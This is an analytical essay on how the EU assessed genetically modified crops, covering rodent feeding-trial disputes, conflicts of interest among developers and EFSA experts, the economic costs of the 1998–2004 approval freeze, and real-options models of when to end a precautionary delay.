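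Toxicologists usually make up for testing only a few animals by raising the dose. If a hundred times the normal intake of a chemical does nothing to 20 rats, a normal intake is probably safe for many more people. But a rat can't eat a hundred times the normal amount of maize. Experiments on whole foods therefore can't rule out rare harms, and confidence that a GM crop is safe has to come mostly from knowing what the inserted gene does, what protein it makes and how the body digests that protein.

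### The dispute over feeding trials

In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues published a two-year study of rats that ate NK603, a glyphosate-tolerant maize, or drank water containing the weedkiller Roundup. They reported more tumours and earlier deaths, and photographs of rats with huge tumours were published worldwide. But each group had only ten males and ten females, of a strain that often develops tumours with age whatever it eats. EFSA concluded that the study's design and analysis could not support its claims. The journal later retracted the paper as inconclusive, and another republished it in 2014.

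The study used groups of ten, which are too small to reliably separate a real effect from chance, whether a trial finds harm or not. But critics of GM crops fairly pointed out that developers' own trials often used groups of about the same size and lasted 90 days, compared with two years for this study.

In April 2013 the European Commission made a 90-day feeding trial on rodents mandatory for every application covering a single genetic modification. The animals eat the whole food, not just the new protein. EFSA published advice on how to carry out the trial. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 503/2013* (2013) committed the Commission to publishing a review of this requirement by 30 June 2016 and to monitoring, in particular, the results of GRACE, an EU research project.

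GRACE had begun in 2012, when scientists, regulators and campaigners were already arguing over whether such trials were useful, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. Its researchers fed rats MON810, the insect-resistant maize grown in Spain, in four 90-day trials and one year-long trial. A second EU project, G-TwYST, tested NK603, the maize in Séralini's study, in two 90-day trials and a longer study that looked for chronic toxicity after one year and cancer after two. A French project, GMO90+, fed both kinds of maize to rats for six months and looked for early signs of harm in their blood, urine and tissues, including changes in gene activity.

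None of the three projects found a health risk. GMO90+ reported no biologically meaningful effects in 2019. In their 2018 brief, *Animal Feeding Studies for GMO Risk Assessment*, the EU projects G-TwYST and GRACE advised dropping the mandatory trial. They argued that a trial with no specific concern to investigate has very little scientific value and does not significantly reduce the remaining uncertainty. If earlier steps raise a concern, researchers can design a trial around it. They also pointed out that EU law requires scientists to avoid unnecessary animal experiments.

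Feeding trials are also hard to interpret because they measure dozens of things at once. If researchers run 50 independent tests on a harmless food at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 92% chance of at least one false positive. Festing (2014), in *The Extended Statistical Analysis of Toxicity Tests Using Standardised Effect Sizes (SESs)*, observed that authors tend to decide somewhat subjectively which significant results to dismiss, and ignore any that fall short of significance. Each side in the GM dispute can find support for its position in such data. Festing proposed putting all the measurements on a common scale so that readers can see the overall pattern of effects.

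The projects' advice is sound within limits, but their experiments tested MON810 and NK603, which had both passed earlier assessments. Nobody had good evidence that either was harmful. The trials showed that rats stay healthy on this maize. They could not show how often a 90-day trial would catch a harmful crop that the earlier steps had missed, because they included no such crop. The stronger argument against requiring these trials is that small groups and limited doses make harm hard to detect.

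The requirement was still in force when the two projects published their advice, almost two years after the deadline for the Commission's review. The 2026 law on gene-edited plants left it in place for crops with genes from unrelated species. EFSA still issues opinions on such crops under the 2003 regulation, including one on the soybean FG72 in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Plants section* news page. Category 2 gene-edited plants will follow separate rules on applications and assessments under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026).

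### A higher standard with gaps in it

Developers and their supporters complain that the standard of proof kept rising even as evidence of safety accumulated. In *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important*, Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth counted 4,485 official risk assessments of GM crops worldwide by the end of 2019. They wrote that every credible assessment had found the crops no riskier than conventional crops. They also cited a 2016 review by the US National Academies, which examined more than 900 publications and found no credible evidence that GM foods were less safe. They expected this record to lead to lighter rules, as it had for laboratory work on genetic modification, but saw the rules get stricter instead.

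The number of assessments somewhat overstates the case, because many countries assess the same crops, often from the same developers' studies. But the standard of proof did rise. EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on an application by Bayer CropScience and Monsanto* concerns a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape submitted for approval in 2009. The companies provided field trials from four seasons, 2008 to 2011. EFSA's panel concentrated on the 2011 trial, which took place after the companies had applied, because it was the only one that met all the panel's requirements at the time of its review.

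The newer trial was better evidence, though. In 2008 the companies compared their plant with one of its own GM parents at five sites, and the only reference varieties were also GM. The 2011 trial used a conventional counterpart and six non-GM varieties at eight sites. A regulator that never raised its standard would have kept accepting the weaker design. The 90-day feeding trial is harder to defend, because it added a cost to every application without making the evidence much more informative.

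Critics of GM crops complain that the assessments leave out the harms they worry about most. In August 2025, EFSA gave a favourable opinion on BASF's application to renew the approval of its herbicide-tolerant maize T25, because it had found no evidence of new hazards, changed exposure or scientific uncertainties that would alter its 2013 assessment. The European Parliament objected that EFSA's opinions had not dealt with several broader environmental, socio-economic and cumulative impacts.

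The safety test in the 2003 regulation does not cover social and economic effects, so EFSA had no reason to assess them. The environmental complaint is more serious. Most approvals cover only imports, so the assessors concentrate on what could happen in Europe and largely leave out what the extra spraying does to land in Brazil or the United States. EFSA's 2010 opinion on statistics also excluded environmental risk, so the careful work on equivalence covered the plant's composition and growth but not its effects on wildlife.

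Researchers can test ecological effects if someone pays for a large enough experiment. In Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations, which began during the freeze, scientists split farmers' fields between GM herbicide-tolerant crops and conventional ones and counted weeds and insects. They planned for about 80% statistical power on the most important measurements. The results, published from 2003, showed fewer weeds and fewer of some insects in GM beet and oilseed rape, and more in GM maize, mainly because of the different herbicides. According to the EFSA opinion, the planners had found it difficult to get biologists to say how large a difference would matter. Nobody can set an equivalence limit for skylarks or bees without that judgment.

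Long-term effects on people are even harder to detect. The National Academies' committee compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten much less. It found no pattern suggesting that GM food caused disease. This makes a large effect less likely, but diets and medical care differ between the two continents in so many ways that the comparison could easily miss a small one.

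Scheduled reviews of an approved crop happen mainly when its approval is up for renewal, normally after ten years. As T25 shows, the assessors then look for new evidence of a problem, and they can find none either because the crop is harmless or because nobody has looked very hard. Meunier (2026), in *The European Commission as absolute ruler over GMO and pesticide legislation?*, a critical article for the French monitoring group Inf'OGM, reports that the Commission has proposed approvals with no time limit. Companies would no longer have to come back every ten years with their monitoring results.

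## 2002 to 2026: who produced and who judged the evidence

The company that wants to sell a GM crop produces most of the evidence that the crop is safe. It designs and pays for the studies, and it owns the seed that anyone else would need to repeat them. This follows from placing the burden of proof on developers, which also spares taxpayers the cost of the studies. But it means that the party with the most to gain from a favourable result controls the studies. The same problem arises when AI companies test their own models.

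A developer can benefit from this position without falsifying anything. It can run a trial too small to detect a difference, or leave an unfavourable study out of the file. A regulator can spot a weak design by reading the file carefully, but can't tell from the file that a study is missing.

### The entomologists' protest

American farmers who bought GM seed had to sign agreements that prohibited research on it, so university scientists needed the seed company's permission to study a crop already growing across the Midwest. In February 2009 about two dozen specialists in maize insects, all at public institutions, complained to the US Environmental Protection Agency that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions". Most withheld their names because they depended on the companies' cooperation.

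The New York Times' *Crop Scientists Say Biotechnology Seed Companies Are Thwarting Research* reports that Ken Ostlie, an entomologist at the University of Minnesota, had to stop a study of maize and rootworms when Syngenta withdrew its permission. Other scientists said that companies sometimes insisted on reviewing findings before publication. The scientists who complained were not opponents of GM crops, which makes their complaint harder to dismiss.

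Their spokesman, Elson Shields of Cornell University, objected above all to companies granting permission selectively. Scientific American's *Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?* quotes a letter in which he wrote that companies based these decisions on how "friendly" or "hostile" they thought a scientist was. This can distort the evidence more than a ban on all outside research would, because the published studies look independent and readers cannot tell who was refused.

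According to Tooker and Ervin, the American Seed Trade Association responded by negotiating with scientists, and the resulting principles gave researchers more freedom to study seed already on sale. By May 2010 companies such as Monsanto had made some concessions, but researchers still found them reluctant to allow independent analysis, according to Resilience's *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (2010). Access to seed on sale also comes too late to inform an approval decision, because the developer still controls who can test the crop before approval.

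### Industry ties and favourable results

Diels, Cunha and colleagues (2011), in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes*, collected 94 journal articles on the health risks or nutritional value of GM foods. Two investigators judged whether each article's conclusions favoured the product. A third, working separately, recorded who had funded the research and who employed the authors.

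All 41 articles with an author from a company that stood to benefit were favourable. Among the articles without such an author, 39 were favourable, 12 were unfavourable and two were neutral. If ties to industry made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand samples. The source of funding showed no link to the findings, as five of six industry-funded articles were favourable, compared with 29 of 37 with other funding. But six articles are too few to draw much from, and about half of the 94 declared no funding.

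These numbers cannot show which scientists were right. If the foods are safe, the unfavourable articles may be wrong. Diels and colleagues also suggested that companies may join only the studies they expect to produce favourable results.

In *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*, Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016) examined a larger sample of 672 articles on how well insect-resistant Bt crops control pests and how long that control lasts before the insects evolve resistance. They could establish for 579 of the articles whether a GM crop company had employed an author or funded the work. The table shows how many of the 579 reached conclusions that suited the companies.

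| Subject | Articles with a company tie | Articles without one |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 81 of 117 (69%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| Durability | 42 of 112 (38%) | 69 of 245 (28%) |
| Both | 123 of 229 (54%) | 126 of 350 (36%) |

Favourable results were therefore about 49% more frequent among articles with a tie, a gap of 18 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because efficacy studies, which tend to have favourable results, made up 51% of the articles with ties but only 30% of the rest. Among articles with ties, favourable results were 32 points more common in efficacy studies than in those on the other subject. Multiplying this by the 21-point difference in the share of efficacy studies gives about 7 points. Differences within each subject account for about 12. The two figures overlap slightly, so they add up to a little more than 18.

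Even the 12 points may not reflect bias. The results may have affected which studies had company ties, since a company may ask not to be named on a study that went badly, or academics may invite a company scientist to be a co-author once the results look good. Studies with ties may also have tested better crops or used different methods.

The finding about choice of subject is the more useful one for a regulator. Even if all its research is honest, a company can tilt the evidence by funding studies of whether its crop works and leaving others to study how long it will keep working. Both studies covered only journal articles, but much of what developers send to EFSA is unpublished, so the size of any effect in those submissions is unknown.

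Groups with an interest in the outcome have also supported research critical of GM crops. *Characterization of scientific studies usually cited as evidence of adverse effects* examined 35 such studies. Three came from the group led by Gilles-Éric Séralini, the biologist behind the disputed 2012 rat study. These three studies were supported by CRIIGEN, an organisation funded by a foundation that backs campaigns against GMOs.

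According to the same paper, only 40% of the 35 studies were free of conflicts, compared with 58% of 698 reports on the safety of GM food. That comparison is misleading, because 17 of the 35 gave no information about funding. Reviewers identified conflicts in 11% of the 35 studies and about 26% of the 698 reports. Guillemaud and colleagues pointed out that the figures for the 698 reports came from a researcher at ChileBio, which GM crop companies fund.

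Reviews of the evidence raise the same concern. Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies' genetically engineered crop study*, found that six of the 20 people who wrote the Academies' 2016 report had financial conflicts that the report did not disclose. Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against GM crops. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the committee's reading of the studies, but they do not show that its conclusions were wrong.

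### EFSA's staff and experts

EFSA's opinions on GM crops come from its GMO Panel, a group of outside experts. Permanent staff in the GMO Unit support the panel but do not vote on its opinions.

The head of that unit left EFSA at the end of March 2008 after five years in the post. Six weeks later she was handling biotechnology regulation for Syngenta, the company named in FoodNavigator's *Case closed?*. For two years after leaving, EU staff rules require officials to report any job they intend to take, so that their former employer can forbid it or set conditions. She told former colleagues about the job four days after starting it. EFSA contacted her about the move only in December 2009, after the German campaign group Testbiotech had begun asking questions. By then she had attended meetings with EFSA as an industry representative.

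EFSA argued that she had run a secretariat and had never decided anything about a GM crop. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, thought this view was too narrow because five years in charge of the unit would have given her valuable insight into how the panels worked. In May 2013 he found maladministration because EFSA had not followed its own procedures and could not produce a record of assessing the possible conflict. He still thought EFSA might be right that no conflict existed.

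EFSA admitted in 2012 that it "regrettably" failed to follow up the information, according to GMWatch's *EFSA admits failure on revolving doors*. It also tightened its rules, so staff must now declare job negotiations with any employer that has a stake in EFSA's work.

An allegation about the chair of the GMO Panel from 2003 to 2012 is potentially more serious. According to Testbiotech's *EU Ombudsman judgement on EFSA GMO Expert Panel 'highly unsatisfactory'*, he worked closely during his first years as chair with a task group at the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), an industry-funded research body. The task group included staff from companies such as Monsanto and was drafting standards for assessing GM plants, and EFSA adopted parts of those standards. If that account is right, companies helped write the standard of proof they would later have to meet.

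The Ombudsman found no conflict of interest between 2009 and 2012 but did not examine 2003 to 2005 in detail. EFSA's later conduct doesn't look like that of an agency captured by industry. In 2010, under the same chair, it proposed the equivalence tests, and it kept them even though the large seed companies objected.

The European Court of Auditors concluded in *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012) that none of the four agencies it examined handled conflicts of interest adequately, although EFSA and the European Medicines Agency had the most advanced rules. EFSA's experts already had to declare their interests every year and again before each meeting. The auditors mainly criticised how EFSA handled those declarations. Two members of its management board gave up positions at an industry-funded organisation after media criticism, but six experts kept their links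 to the same organisation.

The auditors also described a scientific working group in which most members had previously promoted the concept they were reviewing. The group dealt with chemicals, not GM crops, as PAN Europe's *European Ombudsman condemns Food Authority EFSA twice for maladministration* shows. The Food Packaging Forum puts the number who had promoted the concept at ten of 13.

In two other cases, experts resigned from EFSA panels after the agency began proceedings over undeclared interests. EFSA then looked for bias in the scientific work they had contributed to. That is a more direct test of influence than counting ties. EFSA replied to the auditors that it had "already integrated" many of their recommendations, according to EUbusiness' *Food safety watchdog among four slammed by EU court*.

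A British campaign group complained about an expert on EFSA's working group on GM insects, whose employer, the University of Oxford, reportedly owned about 12.5% of a company developing such insects. EFSA replied that it had never treated university employment as a conflict of interest, because doing so would exclude the researchers least involved in commerce. In January 2015 a new European Ombudsman called this view outdated. She found that EFSA should have asked how Oxford kept its investments from influencing its academics. But she rejected complaints about experts who had only written papers with company scientists or worked with the company on publicly funded projects.

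That distinction is sensible, because people qualified to assess GM insects have often had professional contact with the companies that make them. A rule against all such contact would leave EFSA with few experts.

Testbiotech also objected to industry links among the scientists of GRACE, one of the EU projects that advised dropping mandatory feeding trials. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested that it explain more fully why the links did not amount to a conflict of interest (*Ombudsman decision regarding GRACE July 2016*, 2016).

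These rulings were about procedure. None of them found that a GM crop had received a favourable opinion it did not deserve.

### What the 2019 law changed

Regulation 2019/1381, known as the Transparency Regulation, has applied since March 2021 and addresses the problem of missing studies. Both the developer and the laboratory must notify EFSA of each study the developer commissions to support an application. Previously, a company that ran three feeding trials and disliked the result of one could submit the other two, and EFSA had no register showing that the third existed. Now EFSA can compare the application with the register. If a notified study is missing without a good reason, the application is invalid, and EFSA waits six months before it starts checking a corrected one.

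The law also lets citizens read the studies that companies submit and comment on them in public consultations, as FoodNavigator's *EFSA puts F&B at 'competitive disadvantage'* (2025) explains. In exceptional cases, such as serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission further EU-funded studies to verify the evidence.

Food manufacturers say the rules put Europe at a competitive disadvantage and want them changed. The six-month wait is harsh for a clerical mistake, but a notification rule without a penalty would do little to stop companies from hiding bad results.

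The Commission has been evaluating EFSA's performance from 2017 to 2024. Its public consultation in early 2025 drew 188 responses, including 59 from industry and 48 from public authorities, according to Food Safety News' *EFSA's biological hazards work backed in survey* (2025). Respondents rated EFSA's expertise highest on biological hazards and contaminants. These ratings measure reputation and don't show whether notification has brought any unwelcome study to light. The full evaluation was due by 28 March 2026. In its annual report that month, EFSA (2026) called the evaluation "an important opportunity for reflection".

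An evaluation of the new rules that stops at 2024 comes too early for GM crops. Approval takes so long that few crops could have completed the procedure under those rules by then.

The law still lets developers design the studies and choose who carries them out. Guillemaud and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, in which companies, governments and campaign groups would pay into a common fund run by an independent agency. The agency would invite research proposals, and a scientific committee without ties to the contributors would choose among them, so developers could no longer pick the researchers.

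### Who gained from the freeze?

Seed companies wanted approvals, but other groups could profit from delay. In a 2009 article on the political economy of agricultural biotechnology, the economists Graff, Hochman and Zilberman argued that Europe's restrictions suited established interests, including makers of the pesticides that GM crops could replace. Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson used a model of world trade to argue that European farmers could be better off if GM crops were shut out than if everyone were free to grow them, because their competitors in the Americas stood to gain more from the technology.

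The case that pesticide makers lobbied for a delay is weak. Bt crops threaten insecticide sales, but herbicide-tolerant crops help sell weedkiller, and Europe's large chemical companies, including BASF, had their own GM crops awaiting approval. A company that lagged behind Monsanto might still have welcomed a delay, but that motive is not evidence that it lobbied for one.

Protecting farmers explains the freeze itself better, since new varieties of American maize could not enter the EU. It explains the later record poorly, because governments blocked cultivation but not imports. European maize growers therefore have to compete with imported GM maize, most of which they are not allowed to plant.

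British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients before ministers declared anything, so they had little reason to push for new approvals. But they were responding to hostile customers, so their role was itself a result of public opinion.

The influence of campaign groups is the easiest to trace, because they worked in public. Their complaints to the Ombudsman led EFSA to change its rules on conflicts of interest. Their effect on the safety tests is harder to establish. The Commission made 90-day feeding trials mandatory seven months after Séralini's rat study appeared, but the timing alone does not prove that the study caused the rule.

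Economic models cannot separate the influence of protected industries from that of voters when both want the same thing, as they did in 1999. Animal feed is a better test because voters disliked GM products but livestock farmers needed imported soy, and Europe imported it. Commercial pressure therefore explains Europe's imports of GM feed better than it explains the freeze.

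## What the freeze cost and what it gained

From October 1998 to May 2004, the EU approved no new GM products. Some of the products awaiting approval would have sold badly anyway, because British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients before ministers met in Luxembourg. An estimate of what the freeze cost has to leave out sales that would have been lost even without it, whether to hostile shoppers, cheaper competitors or ordinary approval delays.

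### American maize

Before 1997 the United States sold Europe about $300 million of maize a year, roughly 4% of its maize exports, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology. Spain and Portugal, the largest buyers in the EU, took about 1.75 million tons a year. Spanish purchases fell by more than 90% in one year, 1998–99, and Portugal stopped buying. By 2004 the EU took less than 0.1% of American maize exports.

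The collapse in American maize exports to the EU began too early for the freeze to have caused it. Exporters largely stopped bulk shipments in 1997, two years before the Luxembourg declarations. American grain handlers mix maize from many farms, so a shipload was likely to contain varieties that the United States had approved and the EU had not. The freeze then kept the EU from catching up on approvals.

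Consumer rejection doesn't explain the loss of the Spanish market well. European Sources Online's *Public hostility scaring biotech companies away, warns Busquin* reports that support for GM crops and food fell between 1996 and 1999 in every EU country except Spain and Austria. Spanish farmers were growing about 25,000 hectares of insect-resistant maize by 2002.

American soybean exports to the EU also fell, from 9.8 million tons in 1995 to 3.6 million in 2004, although the EU had approved the main GM variety before the freeze. The Pew Initiative thinks cheaper soybeans from Brazil and other countries are the more likely cause. A fall in American sales therefore does not by itself show that the freeze did damage.

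### An estimate of the lost trade

Disdier and Fontagné (2009), in *Trade Impact of European Measures on GMOs Condemned by the WTO Panel*, tried to isolate the effect of the freeze, the stalled applications and the national bans on exports. They used a gravity equation, a standard statistical model that predicts trade between two countries from their size, distance apart and similar factors. Their data covered maize, oilseed rape, cotton seed and maize-based animal feed from 1994 to 2005. They measured how far exports from the three countries that had complained to the WTO fell below the prediction wherever a European measure applied.

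| Exporter | Estimated yearly loss, 2003–2005 | Loss as a share of the country's actual exports of these products |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $1.97 billion | 26.4% |
| Canada | $349.6 million | 28.1% |
| Argentina | $52.2 million | 3.7% |

Argentina lost little because it had mostly authorised only GM crops that its main customers had already approved.

For each product, the model estimates a coefficient, δ, and the measures reduce trade to e^δ times its normal level. For American maize other than seed, δ is −3.44, so sales were about 3% of normal. The published figures imply actual sales of about $12.6 million a year and normal sales of about $392 million, a loss of about $380 million a year. That is more than the United States had earned from all its maize sales to Europe before 1997.

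The method becomes less reliable when very little trade is left. For American oilseed rape, the coefficient δ is −7.59, which implies a loss of $267 million from actual sales of only about $135,000. Given that coefficient's standard error, the loss could be anywhere from about $137 million to $520 million.

The estimate also includes $412 million a year in lost American sales of starch residues, mainly corn gluten for animal feed. The Pew Initiative reported that EU rules had not affected trade in maize by-products, and that Europe still bought more than 54% of American exports of these products in 2004. Without the $412 million, the American total falls to about $1.56 billion.

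Disdier and Fontagné argued that they had separated consumer rejection from the effect of the European measures. GM crops reached Europe in 1996 and the first measures came in 1997, so any rejection should have shown up in the 1996 figures. But support for GM food kept falling until 1999, while governments were introducing the measures. The estimated effect of the measures would therefore include much of that later rejection.

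Exporters also soon found other markets for Canadian oilseed rape and American maize, according to a 2006 study by Smyth, Kerr and Davey that Disdier and Fontagné cite. The $1.97 billion is therefore best read as an upper estimate of sales lost in Europe, and American farmers probably lost much less income than that.

### Field trials and cancelled research

The damage to European research is easier to see. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, counted the notifications that companies and institutes must file before testing a GM plant outdoors. The yearly number fell 76% between 1998 and 2001, to 61. Field trials stayed legal throughout the freeze, but companies had less reason to pay for testing crops they could not expect to sell.

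American field trials increased over the same period. The two counts are not directly comparable, because American developers file every year while a European notification lasts 2.6 years on average. But Lheureux and Menrad concluded that the United States had no decline on the scale of Europe's. Some European research was shrinking for reasons other than the freeze. The share of trials devoted to crops with altered starch, oils or other qualities had been falling since 1995, and it also fell in the United States, which had no freeze.

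In a survey for the European Commission, 39% of all respondents and 61% of private companies said they had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission calls on EU Member States to intensify efforts in life sciences*. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that about 22% of respondents named legal uncertainty as their main reason. Others cited low public acceptance or an uncertain market.

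The 22% probably understates the freeze's effect, since a company that cannot get approval also faces an uncertain market. But CORDIS, the Commission's news service, was inconsistent about the cause. *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU* attributes the same 76% fall to public opposition.

The freeze was meant to hold GM crops back until Europe could be surer they were safe. While it lasted, companies ran far fewer field trials, which supply a core part of the evidence in a safety assessment.

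Ludlow and colleagues blame European precaution for a fall in the EU's share of world investment in agricultural research, from a third in 1995 to less than 8% in 2014. Their source is an industry association's web page on chemical crop protection, so the figure is weak evidence about GM crops.

### Approval costs, yields and emissions

Developers pay for safety evidence with or without a freeze. In 2007 Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford estimated that getting one insect-resistant or herbicide-tolerant maize through regulation in its main markets cost roughly $6 million to $15 million. In a 2011 industry survey, the consultancy Phillips McDougall put the regulatory cost of a new GM trait at about $35 million, out of a total development cost of $136 million. These are worldwide costs of meeting the burden of proof, and the freeze made them harder to recover by postponing sales. Such delays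 hurt small companies most. Multinationals ran 65% of European field trials, while small and medium-sized firms ran only 6%, according to CORDIS's *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*.

Farmers lost any income the GM crops would have earned them. Australian states imposed moratoria on GM canola, a type of oilseed rape. Ludlow and colleagues cite an estimate that the delay cost A$485 million and led farmers to apply an extra 6.5 million kilograms of pesticide ingredients.

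Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim calculated in 2022 that if EU farmers had grown GM crops as widely as American farmers do, greenhouse gas emissions would be 33 million tonnes a year lower, equal to 7.5% of the EU's agricultural emissions. Most of the reduction would come from farmers elsewhere clearing less forest and grassland, because higher European yields would reduce the need for imports.

That result depends on how much land farmers abroad would leave uncleared, which nobody can observe directly. It also measures the effect of Europe's long refusal to plant GM crops, most of which came after 2004. Without the freeze, governments would probably still have used national bans to oppose cultivation.

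### Zambia and Golden Rice

In 2002, when drought left nearly three million Zambians short of food, President Levy Mwanawasa refused American maize because some of it was genetically modified, and called it "poison". Zambian officials doubted that it was safe and feared that if farmers planted the grain, it would mix with local maize and endanger exports to Europe. Several neighbouring countries accepted GM maize once it had been milled, because it could then no longer be planted, but Zambia refused milled maize as well.

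The Pew Initiative reports that President George W. Bush blamed European restrictions for such refusals and for worsening famine, and that EU officials vehemently rejected the charge. Zambia's fear for its exports connects its decision to Europe, but that fear cannot explain why it refused flour. Zambia's own health worries explain that better. The World Food Programme found other grain, and there is no reliable count of deaths caused by the refusal.

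Golden Rice has led to a more specific estimate and a more bitter argument. Scientists engineered the rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. Wesseler and Zilberman estimated in 2014 that delaying the rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India since 2002. They reasoned that a government would accept such losses only if it believed approval would cost at least $199 million a year, and they took that sum as a measure of the opposition's power.

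The estimate that the delay to Golden Rice lost 1.4 million life-years in India assumes that the rice was ready in 2002. The version announced in 2000 contained little beta-carotene, and one with much more followed only in 2005. Stone and Glover argued in 2016 that breeders still had no variety that yielded as well as ordinary rice, so campaigners could not have been the main cause of the delay. Indian researchers reported in 2017 that one version of the inserted DNA stunted the plants. Supporters answer that strict rules on field trials also slowed the breeding. If the rice works as intended, the delay surely led to some deaths, but regulation alone did not cause the whole estimated loss, and the EU's freeze, which did not apply in India, caused even less of it.

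### What Europe gained

The labelling and traceability rules are the clearest gain, since governments had made them a condition of new approvals. They gave shoppers a reliable way to avoid GM ingredients but hardly any way to choose them, because manufacturers had replaced GM ingredients to avoid the label. More than a year after the rules took effect, the Pew Initiative found few if any labelled products on sale. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed, the main use of imported GM crops, need no label.

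The freeze may also have calmed the public. After 1999, support for GM crops and food stabilised in France and Germany and rose in most other EU countries, according to European Sources Online. Nobody can tell whether the freeze caused this or the earlier alarm faded on its own.

The freeze also gave Europe time to observe the effects of growing GM crops in the United States. In 2000 scientists identified horseweed in Delaware that survived glyphosate, the weedkiller sprayed on most herbicide-tolerant crops, and resistant weeds later spread across much of the country. European farmers avoided resistance from herbicide-tolerant crops by not growing them, but heavy use of glyphosate in vineyards and orchards has still produced some resistant weeds in Europe.

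The freeze does not seem to have protected anyone from unsafe food. Ludlow and colleagues describe two EU reviews, from 2001 and 2010, that together covered 131 projects and more than 500 research groups. Both concluded that genetic modification was no riskier than conventional plant breeding. The second, the European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research*, drew on 50 projects about environmental effects, food safety and risk assessment methods. The EU paid for this research, so conflicts of interest are less of a concern than in company studies. The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion about food in 2016.

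Those reviews came too late for ministers to use in 1999. A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist. Whether the freeze was reasonable depends on what ministers could expect to learn by waiting and what was lost with each year of delay.

### The value of waiting

Economists have a method for weighing such a choice, which Demont, Wesseler and Tollens introduce in *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops* with the example of a farmer who is thinking of switching to herbicide-tolerant sugar beet. He would need a new planting machine that has a net cost of €1,600 and cannot be resold. The new beet would earn him an extra €300 a year if prices are high and €100 if they are low. High and low prices are equally likely, and he will know which he faces after a year.

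At a discount rate of 10%, €300 a year for ever is worth €3,000 today and €100 a year is worth €1,000. The average is €2,000, so buying the machine now has an expected profit of €400. If he waits, he will buy only if prices are high. That gives him a 50% chance of a €1,400 profit a year from now, which is worth €636 today. Waiting is therefore €236 better, even though he gives up a year's extra income. Waiting would not be better if he could resell the machine at full price, or if he would know no more next year than he does now.

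A government deciding whether to release a GM crop is in a similar position if the crop could do permanent damage. Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2002), in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, derive a rule for when to stop waiting:

W ≥ [β/(β − 1)] × (I − R)

W is the yearly benefit that would end if farmers stopped growing the crop, mainly extra income. I is the irreversible cost, such as lost biodiversity or modified genes spreading into wild beet. R is the irreversible benefit, such as lasting harm avoided by using less pesticide. The factor β/(β − 1) is always greater than one, and β comes from this formula:

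β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the risk-free interest rate, σ is how much the benefits fluctuate from year to year, and δ is the rate of return lost by waiting (a different δ from the one in the trade model). With the paper's risk-free rate of 4.5% and required return of 10.5%, and no upward trend in benefits, the factor is about 1.08 when σ is 10%, 1.59 when it is 30% and 2.44 when it is 50%. The more uncertain the benefits, the further they must exceed the permanent damage before release makes sense.

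### One euro per household

For the EU as a whole, Demont and colleagues estimated that herbicide-tolerant sugar beet would bring €199 of reversible benefits and €1.59 of irreversible benefits per hectare each year. The average factor was 1.67. The largest irreversible cost that the EU should tolerate is then:

I* = R + W ÷ 1.67 = 1.59 + 199 ÷ 1.67 ≈ €121 per hectare per year

The factor makes a large difference between countries. Finnish growers stood to gain €251 per hectare and French growers €179. But Finnish profits had fluctuated much more, so Finland's factor was 3.69 and France's was 1.25. Finland should therefore tolerate at most €69 of permanent damage per hectare, and France €145.

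Across the EU, €121 per hectare comes to about €103 million a year, or €0.69 per household. Averaging the factor differently gives €1.10, and the paper's final figure is roughly one euro. The freeze was right for sugar beet only if the average household valued the possible permanent damage at more than that. Otherwise, avoiding the risk did not justify giving up €169 million a year.

The same three economists leaned toward different answers at different times. In 2002 they doubted that households would accept a loss of biodiversity for so small a sum. In the later chapter, Demont and colleagues found it hard to believe that the real damage could be as large as the tolerable damage, which was 76 times the estimated irreversible benefit from the same kinds of environmental effect. The first argument depends on what people would pay to avoid a harm they fear, and the second on how large the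 harm is likely to be.

The calculation also leaves out most of the uncertainty people were arguing about. It estimates the factor from changes in sugar beet profits between 1973 and 1995 and assumes that the irreversible costs are known, so a sudden discovery about wild beet would not change the factor.

The political scientist Meira Hanson argued in *Comment on Demont, Wesseler and Tollens* that much of the GM debate is about ignorance, meaning harms that nobody has thought to look for, and that the missing information may arrive only after farmers plant the crops widely. A government that waited would then learn nothing unless another country planted them first. She added that refusing a crop also has irreversible effects. If Golden Rice works, a child who goes blind during the delay will still be blind after regulators approve it.

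### When the possible harm is catastrophic

In the sugar beet model, permanent damage is a known yearly cost. For a rare disaster, the nearest equivalent is its yearly probability multiplied by the loss. If the EU should tolerate €103 million a year, it could accept a crop that might cause a €1 trillion disaster only if the probability were below about one in 10,000 a year. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take around 30,000 independent years of growing the crop without a disaster. Nobody can collect that evidence by waiting, so the answer would depend on a guessed probability.

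An average can also be the wrong measure. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009, about climate change, that if the probability of ever-larger losses shrinks too slowly, the expected loss is infinite. No finite benefit could then satisfy the rule, whatever the factor. Critics replied that a society's losses are limited, but the result then depends heavily on the limit the analyst chooses.

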